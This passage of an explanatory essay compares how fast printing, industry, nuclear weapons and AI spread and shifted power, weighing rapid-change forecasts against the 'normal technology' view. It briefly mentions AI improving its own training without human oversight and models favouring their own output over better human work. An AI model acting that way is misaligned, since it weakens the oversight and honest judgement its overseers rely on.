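Pensioners best show that people can have political influence without working. Most are retired, but they vote in large numbers, and American politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Courts also protect people who have nothing to offer a government. These protections are hard to remove, but they depend on officials to carry out court judgments and election results. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and a civil service run by AI would need some way to do the same.

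Ownership could replace wages as a source of income and influence. Around six in ten Americans own some shares, often through pension plans, but the richest tenth own almost nine tenths of the total. A public fund that held shares in AI companies for everyone would spread the gains more evenly. Setting one up would be easier while most voters still have bargaining power.

People may also find new work. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It estimates that 6 to 16 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market,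 as of October 2026*, Berger expects painful changes in particular jobs over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

These forecasts are based on a past in which machines replaced some human abilities and left others in demand. Carvalho objects that displaced workers used to move into jobs that needed more thinking, and that AI may leave them no jobs to move into. He could be right if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. Until then, new jobs are a strong reason to doubt that most people will lose their bargaining power.

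AI could strengthen citizens too. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had groups of people in Britain discuss divisive questions. Participants preferred an AI's summary of their shared position to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Cheap legal advice from AI could also help tenants or small unions that can't afford lawyers.

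Governments can use AI as well, and there is evidence of its effect on real politics. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The technology predates ChatGPT, and China's government was already powerful. Still, this is direct evidence that AI has helped a government control its citizens while it still needed their work.

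## The cases compared on the same measures

AI has spread much faster than printing or industrial machinery did, and its leading companies became rich within four years. But nuclear weapons changed relations between states faster than AI, printing or industrialisation did. AI has not yet clearly produced a lasting change in who makes decisions.

### Eight cases in one table

Each count of years in the table starts with the first version of the technology that its intended users could put to practical use. For printing this is Gutenberg's press, and for industry it is Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine, which he patented in 1769, the same year as Watt's improved steam engine. For nuclear weapons it is the first test in July 1945, and for AI it is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "Wide use" means that about half of the likely users had adopted the technology.

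A question mark means serious doubt about the date or about the technology's role in the change. "Not yet" means no such change was visible by December 2026.

| Case | First use | Wide use | Change in resources | Change in who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and the Reformation | 9 | 30–50 | 75–150 | 75–105 |
| Industry: Britain and China | 2 | 31–61 | 31–91 | 73 |
| Industry: power within Britain | 2 | 31–64 | 37–51 for weavers; 31–81? for owners | 51 for employers; 63–77 for manufacturers; 98–115? for working men |
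| Nuclear weapons | 0 | No such stage | 0 | 0?–23 |
| AI: use and output | 0 | 3 for US adults; not yet for US firms | Not yet? | Not yet |
| AI: companies and governments | 0 | 3 for US adults | 3–4 | Not yet? |
| AI: United States and China | 0 | 3 for US adults; no figure for China | 4? | Not yet |
| AI: workers and citizens | 0 | Not yet (45 percent of US workers) | 4? | Not yet |

First use means use in Strasbourg for printing, Britain for industry, and the United States for nuclear weapons and AI. The older technologies took far longer to reach most countries.

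The eight rows describe only four technologies. All the AI rows cover the same four years, so they are not independent evidence. A stock market crash or a technical breakthrough could change several of them at once.

### AI leads in spread, nuclear weapons in power

AI reached half of American adults of working age in about three years, while printing and spinning machines took at least thirty to reach a similar share of their likely users. AI's lead is smaller when measured by how heavily people use it. Bick and colleagues found that in fewer than 3 percent of work tasks, at least half of the people who perform the task use AI for it. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 10.6 percent of American workers used generative AI every workday about two years after ChatGPT's release. Firms also lag behind their workers in adopting AI. Even if AI took another twenty years to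 reach most firms and tasks, it would still have spread faster than printing did.

Nuclear weapons changed the balance of resources immediately, because the United States began with a monopoly. AI companies are the next fastest case. Anthropic's revenue started from almost nothing and doubled relative to the US government's about every four months between 2023 and 2025, while rising industrial states took 18 to 26 years to double their output relative to a rival's.

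The change for workers looks much less unusual. Young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI is falling relative to other jobs at a rate that would halve it about every 12 years, while hand-loom weavers' pay halved relative to factory pay about every 11 years. Jobs and pay are different resources, and the American figure may overstate the national effect. But even at face value, that figure doesn't show AI hurting these workers faster than machines hurt the weavers.

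Nuclear weapons were also the fastest to change who decides, whether the change is dated to Japan's surrender or to the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years later. For AI, the closest equivalent is Anthropic's decision in 2026 about who could use a powerful hacking model. That control lasted a few months, and the government soon showed that it could switch off the company's newest models.

The blanks in this column do not mean that AI is slow. A comparable change by 2045 would still match the 23 years between the first bomb and the treaty, and one by 2097 would match the pace of the quickest political change of the Reformation.

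### Newcomen or Watt, 1956 or 2022

Several other dates are reasonable starting points for AI. In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which convinced many researchers that the method worked. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Steam also has more than one possible starting point, because Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, long before Watt improved it.

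| Starting point | Years to wide use | Years to a change in who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI from 1956 | 69 | More than 70 |
| AI from 2012 | 13 | More than 14 |
| AI from 2017 | 8 | More than 9 |
| AI from 2022 | 3 | More than 4 |
| Steam from Newcomen, 1712 | 118 | 130 |
| Steam from Watt, 1769 | 61 | 73 |

This comparison dates wide use of AI to 2025, when more than half of working-age Americans used it, and wide use of steam to 1830, when it began to matter for British growth. For steam, it dates the change in who decides to the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842.

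AI spread faster than steam whenever the two starting points are of the same kind, but how much faster depends heavily on the dates chosen. Newcomen's engine mostly pumped water out of mines, so its nearest counterpart is probably the AI of 2012, which did a few narrow tasks well. Measured from those two points, AI spread about nine times as fast as steam. Measured from Watt and ChatGPT, it spread about twenty times as fast. Starting AI in 1956 and steam with Watt makes AI look slower, at 69 years against 61 for steam, but this compares the naming of a research field with the patent on a useful machine.

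In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner gives an extreme example of a bad starting point. Hero of Alexandria built a small device spun by steam in the first century AD, and counting from then would give steam a lag of more than 1,700 years. Heilbroner explains that a useful engine needed large, accurately shaped iron cylinders, and that even Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. Early neural networks similarly needed faster chips and more data than were then available. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that interest in AI collapsed twice, after the booms of the 1950s and the 1980s. Counting from 1956 treats those years as slow diffusion, although there was very little AI to diffuse.

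Bick and colleagues avoid the problem by counting from each technology's first mass-market product. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) describes a stricter rule that energy researchers use. A technology's formative phase starts when companies first sell it two years in a row and ends when 2.5 percent of potential users have it. This phase lasted 22 years on average for 16 energy technologies. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and more than 2.5 percent of Americans were probably using ChatGPT within months of its release, so AI's formative phase took about three years.

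The choice of starting date matters little for nuclear weapons, because counting from the discovery of fission in 1938 adds less than seven years to every entry. According to Grubler and colleagues, the Second World War also shortened the formative phases of jet aircraft and nuclear power plants, because military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions.

### New cars, old cars and railway tracks

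Measured speed also depends on what researchers count. When regulators required catalytic converters, every new American car had one within a year. But it took ten years for 80 percent of all cars on American roads to have one, and twenty years for 98 percent. Flows, such as sales, usually change much faster than stocks, such as the cars on the road.

Some of the evidence on AI comes from flows, or from stocks that turn over quickly. The payroll study of young workers followed people aged 22 to 25, a group that turns over every four years. A cut in hiring therefore shows up almost at once in this group, but would take decades to work through the whole labour force. Comparing the study's figure with the share of land a German prince held in 1600 makes AI look faster than it is.

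The most useful comparison from Grubler and colleagues is between railways in the United States and the Soviet Union. In both countries, diesel and electric locomotives took 12 or 13 years to go from 1 percent to half of rail traffic, because they could run on existing track. On the same measure, improving the track took about 26 years, and building the networks took 54 years in the United States and 37 in the Soviet Union. The two countries had very different governments and economies, which suggests that the size of the job mattered more than who was in charge.

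ChatGPT's users already had the phones and internet connections they needed, much as a new locomotive can run on existing track. Reaching half of American adults in three years is fast even for a technology with that advantage. Reorganising hospitals, factories and ministries around AI is more like rebuilding the track, and the railway figures are a reason to expect that it will take longer.

American breweries adopted the tin can even faster, going from 10 to 90 percent in about two years, but nobody thinks that changed who governs. How fast an industrial invention spreads depends largely on how much it costs to adopt and how profitable it is. Cans were an easy purchase, and ChatGPT's basic version was free.

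### Four years of evidence

The record for AI stops in 2026, which biases the comparison in two opposite ways. Slow effects have not had time to appear, so assuming they never will would make AI look weak. Any effect that has already appeared took four years or less, so averaging only those effects would make AI look fast even if most of its effects take fifty years.

One solution is to compare every technology at the same age. In 1454, four years after printing began, Gutenberg was still working on his Bible. In 1773 Arkwright's first water-powered mill had been running for two years, and Watt had not yet sold an engine. By July 1949 the United States had had the bomb for four years, had perhaps ended a war with it, and was about to lose its monopoly. At the same age, AI has spread much further and drawn far more resources than printing or cotton machinery had, but it has had less effect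 on power than nuclear weapons had.

This test doesn't show that AI will stay ahead, because its early lead in spread may not last through the slower stages and investors could lose some of the money they have put into AI companies. The blanks could also fill quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

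### The technologies people forget

Printing, steam and nuclear weapons are famous because they mattered, whereas people began comparing AI with them before anyone knew how it would turn out. The historical cases can show roughly how long a power shift took when one happened, but they can't show how likely a new technology is to cause one, because they are not a random sample of promising inventions.

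Grubler and colleagues cite the sociologist Everett Rogers, who warned that researchers mostly study innovations that succeed. For example, Indonesian households make a good case study because they switched quickly from older cooking fuels to bottled gas. India tried many times to change household fuels but saw no comparably quick switch. The system of interchangeable parts began in France and was later developed independently in England, but it failed to take root in either country. Heilbroner attributes its success in America to government support, expensive labour and the absence of guilds.

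Selection probably also distorts the measured lags. If an invention contributes to a political change two centuries later, few people will connect the two. Famous cases may therefore over-represent technologies whose effects arrived soon enough for someone to notice the link. If so, the typical lag is longer than those in the table.

### The trend since 1779

Adoption lags have been shrinking for two centuries, as *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, an early study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, already found. Beating Gutenberg is therefore a low bar for AI, and a fairer test is whether it beats the trend. Fink and colleagues fitted a line to the adoption lags of technologies invented between 1779 and 2009, and their estimates imply

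Expected lag in years = e^(4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820))

The formula gives 14 years for mobile phones, invented in 1973, to reach the average country, which matches the estimate. For the internet (1983) it gives 13 years, but the estimate is 6. For solar power (1954) it gives 17 years, but the estimate is 56. For a technology that appeared in 2022, it gives about 8 years. Fitting the line only to technologies invented after 1990 gives an expected lag of about a year and a half, but that group contains only three generations of mobile network.

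ChatGPT reached nearly every country within days, faster than both predictions, but a few early users are not comparable with the national data behind the formula. Epoch AI's comparison with American household products is fairer, and it suggests that ChatGPT spread about four times as fast as the trend predicted, whereas AI spread ten to seventeen times as fast as printing. Much of AI's apparent speed therefore reflects the faster spread of new technologies in general today, but AI probably still spread faster than that trend.

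The trend is also less smooth than the formula suggests. *Technological Change and the International System* charts twenty technologies from 1820 to 2009 and shows adoption speeding up and slowing down in waves. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five clusters of new technology since 1770, with gaps of 10 to 30 years between them. Part of AI's lead could come from such a wave. The formula also predicts a lag of about 4,700 years for a technology invented in 1450, so it is unreliable far outside its range.

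All of this evidence concerns how quickly technologies spread. No one has a similar series for how quickly they shift power, and four technologies are too few to establish a trend.

### The objection that machines don't make history

Many historians reject the idea that technologies shift power by themselves. The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) points to inventions that never reached their full development, such as the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. It argues that social conditions and technologies shape each other. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. Crediting the atomic bomb alone with Japan's surrender would be an easy way to do so.

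Heilbroner takes a middle position, which he calls "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher William James. Karl Marx had written that the hand-mill gives society the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner agrees that machines impose some social arrangements, because a steam-powered factory needs workers who keep fixed hours and managers who supervise them. But Soviet factories used similar machines without capitalists, so the technology did not determine who owned the factories. Society also influenced technology, since ambitious manufacturers helped to bring about the steam-mill.

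Competition can make a technology harder to refuse. A ruler may reject a new weapon, but a neighbour who adopts it may win the next war. Over a century and across many rival states, the technology's effects can look almost inevitable, even though each city or ruler had a choice. But the pressure is not always strong. The Ottoman Empire went without a press for Turkish books for some 270 years and remained a great power for much of that time.

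The speed at which power shifted can be compared across technologies even if other causes also contributed. Similarly, a doctor can compare how soon patients recover after two operations, although age and nursing also affect recovery. The comparison needs only a consistent rule for dating when each technology came into use and when power changed.

This reply works only if the technology made some difference. If power would have shifted anyway, the time since the technology arrived doesn't measure its effect. There is little doubt that nuclear weapons made a difference, because a treaty about who may have the bomb could not exist without the bomb. The evidence from printers' deaths makes it likely that printing did too. The votes of British working men are the weakest case. France gave all men the vote in 1848 with much less industry than Britain, so the 98 to 115 years in the table may not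 measure an effect of machinery.

### What the cases have in common

In every case except perhaps the bomb, people had to reorganise before a technology gave them much power. Luther needed printers and preachers, and factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they benefited from electric motors. Ding and Dafoe make the same point about militaries, noting that buying one dynamo did not electrify a navy. Even rich countries can differ in how much they use a technology long after it appears. By their calculation, the United States used computers at nearly twice Japan's rate between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers. With AI, part of the delay comes from people learning to use it. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their work tasks than newer users do.

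Rivals also respond. Catholic authors printed replies to Luther, the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the Americans, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best public American models. A quick response can keep a power shift from lasting, which is one reason the speed of invention predicts so little about lasting shifts in power.

Those who already hold power adopt new technologies too. The Church was among early printers' best customers, and Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after protests. Ding and Dafoe point out that a general-purpose technology can preserve the existing order if the strongest armies also have the strongest civilian industries.

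### Where AI differs

Hundreds of independent printers owned Europe's presses, and governments owned nuclear weapons. A few private companies own most of the leading AI models, while more than a billion people use them. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) sees the same combination of wide access and concentrated production in earlier computing technologies. This combination means that AI's users and owners can both gain power, and that a government that wants control needs to deal with only a few companies.

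AI is also easier to copy than a bomb, because anyone can download an open-weight model, while making bomb material requires large plants. Makrehchi concludes that treaties of the kind that limited nuclear weapons may be too slow for AI. That is probably true of models already public, but the chips and data centres behind the most capable models are easier to find and count.

The largest difference may be that AI can help to improve AI. Earlier technologies did something similar to some extent. Steam engines pumped water from the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools, but people had to design each improvement. GitHub has now used AI to rewrite the program behind its own AI coding agent, with an engineer in charge. Makrehchi proposes a stricter test for a break with the past, which is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training, evaluation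 or deployment without human oversight. The GitHub project doesn't meet that test. If AI systems met it, the lags of earlier technologies would be a much poorer guide to the pace of AI, because those lags mostly reflect how long people took to learn, invest and reorganise.

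## Whether AI's effect on power will speed up

AI has so far changed very little about who can impose decisions on whom. Some economists and AI researchers expect that to change within a few years, because they think AI will soon do most AI research. Others expect models to keep improving quickly but think companies, courts and ministries will take decades to reorganise around them.

### "We Must Act Now" and a century in a decade

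In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". According to Lichtenberg's *We are driving in the fog* (2026), they say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that economists, governments and companies must therefore start preparing now. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, says in *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years.

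The list of signatories is weaker evidence for fast change than it looks. The statement is only about what "may" or "could" happen, so an economist who thinks a rapid transformation has a one in ten chance can sign it. Daron Acemoglu, who has long been sceptical about AI's effect on productivity, signed and said he wanted to redirect AI so that it benefits workers. Korinek is on leave at Anthropic, which has an interest in people believing its product will transform the economy.

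William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, made a more detailed argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Technological progress depends on research effort, and the number of human researchers grows by only a few percent a year. They estimated that the amount of mental work AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI can match human researchers, total research effort would therefore rise sharply. They think this could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even though experiments take time and new ideas get harder to find.

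At ten times the usual pace, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months instead of four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect governments to deliberate ten times as fast, so new weapons and new ways to seize power could arrive before anyone has agreed on rules for them. But their argument is about technology, and political change need not speed up as much.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

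In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group later pushed its dates back, then brought them forward again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, the group's most bullish forecaster had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

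The biggest reason for the change was a report in early November, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 (about 2^0.8). Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent.

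They then estimated the arrival date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in models' research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI adds to their output, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

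The dates are less independent than they look because much of the evidence comes from one company, and outsiders can't check all of it. Naam (2026) complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the public report.

The group had earlier forecast somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Dates that move by more than a year within months can't be very precise, even though forecasters should respond to new evidence.

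Automating AI research would not guarantee runaway progress either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research work, more work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link could fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling of the pace shows that this shortage is not already blocking progress, but it could still become serious later. In a revised version, he adds that his conclusions depend on taking METR's report at face value.

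### The sevenfold break in OpenAI's data

OpenAI provided a different kind of evidence on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts:

Loss = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of zero. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

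In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, or e^loss, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. It had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

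A backlog at OpenAI could explain the break even if AI did not help cause it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use computing capacity it had not used for pretraining. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has caught up.

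Broader measures of ability show no matching break. METR hypothesised in a note of 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

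The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, did speed up, but much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers began training models to reason step by step. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, argues that this was mainly OpenAI's acceleration and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by about twofold. Anthropic's recent gains may therefore come from the same training method arriving later rather than from AI improving AI.

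AI progress has clearly accelerated since 2022, but it is much less certain that AI is causing the acceleration. A training method adopted late or a backlog of research could produce a similar acceleration for a year or two.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but spread over decades.

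Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, application and adoption. The review journal Jotwell gives an example from law: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an application, and adoption happens when many law firms start using the tool. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide adoption into two parts: people learning to use a product, and organisations or laws changing to fit it.

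They see limits at every step. They think AI research is far from automating itself and may be unusually bad at finding new approaches. Building products is slow because a model can do well on tests and still be of little use to customers. Narayanan also stresses this gap in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank. Users change their habits gradually. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. Organisations and laws can take longest to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

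AI also often speeds up a step that was not holding up the work. If lawyers on both sides of a case can write twice as many filings, neither side gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many benefits in law and science to be lost to this kind of competition.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, makes a similar case in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Someone who saw Newcomen's steam engine in 1712 could have correctly predicted that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later because engineers first had to make engines smaller, safer and more efficient. This is a strong reason not to assume that a working machine will soon change society. AI may differ, however, because it could help to design its successors, which steam engines could not do.

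Narayanan and Kapoor's critics focus on that difference. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement the central question and was surprised that their essay barely discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems can't remove them. A regulator, for example, takes just as long to approve a device designed by a cleverer model. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

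They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That is now less certain. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that language models would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. For the prediction to be wrong, models would have to clearly beat those forecasters, not just match them.

### Tests on real work

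Epoch AI tested models on jobs its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

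The November results are also evidence of rapid progress. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points above the best score from October, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The results are therefore a better guide to late 2026 than to 2028. A model's general score may also be a poor predictor of its performance on this work, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index but scored only 65 percent on this test.

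Naam measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, and finds a much larger gap between tests and real work. An estimate based on test scores gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Naam calculates about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the test-based estimate is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Comparing the same models narrows the gap to factors of 33 and 41. Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be far ahead. These objections could shrink the gap, but their effect would have to be very large to close it.

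### After the mathematical results

In autumn 2026 AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Pachocki wrote afterwards that AI could conceivably bring a similar rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Sceptics have not changed their minds much. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough should not cast doubt on their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. On 19 November 2026 the technology scholar Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in How to Think About Technology, that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

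Mathematics, like rewriting software, suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result. A correct proof also needs no customers, licence or retrained staff. AI research has some of these advantages, because researchers can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss, though the experiment may take a lot of computing power. Hospitals have almost none of these advantages. So although the proofs are good evidence that AI can contribute new ideas to research, they are weak evidence that large organisations will change faster.

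### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job runs when only part of it speeds up:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a transition would normally take 40 years, roughly as long as factories needed to benefit from electric motors. If 80 percent of it runs ten times faster, 32 of the 40 years shrink to 3.2. The other 8 years don't change, so the transition takes about 11 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 8.

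| Share that speeds up | How many times faster | Length of a 40-year transition | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 22 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 2 | 24 years | 8 years |
| 80% | 10 | 11 years | 8 years |
| 80% | 100 | 8.3 years | 8 years |
| 95% | 10 | 5.8 years | 2 years |

If AI can speed up 80 percent of the transition, making AI a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves less than three years. Enabling it to speed up 95 percent of the transition saves more than five years. Improvements in the best models will therefore matter less and less unless AI also takes over more of the slow steps.

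To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of the process, because 10 percent left at its old pace would take the full ten years. The same calculation can test claims about AI research. If AI has made that research 1.7 times as fast, it must have sped up at least 41 percent of the process.

The formula assumes that steps happen one after another and that the slow ones take as long as before. But organisations can do some steps at the same time, and a war or a fierce competitor may force them to hurry. AI could also lengthen a slow step, for example by giving the judge more filings to read.

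Some of the longest delays in earlier power shifts had little to do with technology. Better looms, for example, would not have made Parliament give working men the vote sooner.

### Can AI do the work of adoption?

Much of the work of adopting AI is skilled labour, such as connecting new software to old records, testing it, rewriting procedures and training staff. OpenAI already sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere do this. If AI could do this work, the share of the transition that speeds up might rise from 80 to 95 percent, and the shortage of engineers that Ding emphasises would matter less.

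AI has done this kind of work well in software, where it has rewritten very large programs in days or months. Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid freelance projects, including architecture and video, to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5 percent at the test's release to 15.8 percent with Claude Fable 5. But a freelance project comes with a clear brief, whereas someone reorganising a hospital must find out how its wards really work before persuading people who may lose status or jobs.

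AI will probably take over much of the technical work of adoption before it can do much about the resistance.

### Can institutions be bypassed?

New companies can sometimes avoid the problem. A firm that builds its accounts department around AI from the start has nothing to reorganise, and it can take customers from older rivals without persuading their managers to change. This works best in markets that anyone may enter, such as most software, and less well where a start-up needs permission, as it would to run air traffic control or open a hospital.

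Individuals can also bypass their institutions, but this doesn't always change much. Most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The models have improved a lot since, so the figure may be much higher now, but doctors remain liable for their mistakes.

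Governments are the hardest institutions to bypass, but they can move quickly when they feel threatened. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic's newest models switched off with only a letter. The same urgency could speed up military adoption, since a government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead might drop its usual rules on testing and purchasing. Institutional delay is therefore a better reason to expect slow change in hospitals than in armies.

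### Can capability alone move power?

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory explains how technologies spread, but power can shift without a technology spreading, as it did with nuclear weapons. AI that broke widely used encryption or designed a new weapon could also shift power long before ordinary firms had reorganised. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption, which alarmed the US government while few people had access to the models.

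Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60 percent. Thompson suggests that the first country to have it might gain a lasting advantage in global power. Lifland and colleagues share the concern but say the advantage might not last, because China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

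Even an extraordinary capability may give its owner little leverage, as the American nuclear monopoly showed. It shifts power only if the owner can use it without unacceptable consequences and opponents can't quickly copy or avoid it. AI could meet those conditions in hacking or espionage well before it changes the balance between employers and workers, which depends on how thousands of firms organise their work. If AI does shift power suddenly, it will most likely do so between states or between a state and a few companies.

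### What would favour each side

| Disagreement | Evidence for rapid change | Evidence for slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up its own development? | Several developers' models improve faster and faster on broad measures, even when computing capacity grows no faster | The steep fall in loss ends within a year or two, and no superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028 |
| Can AI do the work of adoption? | Ordinary hospitals and manufacturers reorganise in months, with AI doing most of the technical work | Models meet Epoch AI's employee standard, but AI's share of American working hours still rises by only about a percentage point a year |
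| Can institutions be bypassed? | New firms built around AI displace established ones in regulated industries | AI-based firms win in software but remain marginal in health care, law and transport |
| Can capability alone move power? | A government makes a major concession because of a capability that few people can use | Rivals copy each new capability, or defend against it, before its owner gains anything |

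Narayanan and Kapoor expect even excellent models to have slow effects, so a disappointing new model would be little evidence for or against their view. The best test would come if the AI Futures Project were right about the technology. If AI outperformed experts at nearly everything in 2028 and most workplaces looked much the same in 2035, the obstacles would have to lie outside the models. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that the world would look much the same in 2027.

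The case for rapid change will face its first serious test sooner, because Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, they will have been wrong about the date, but not necessarily about what happens once one exists.
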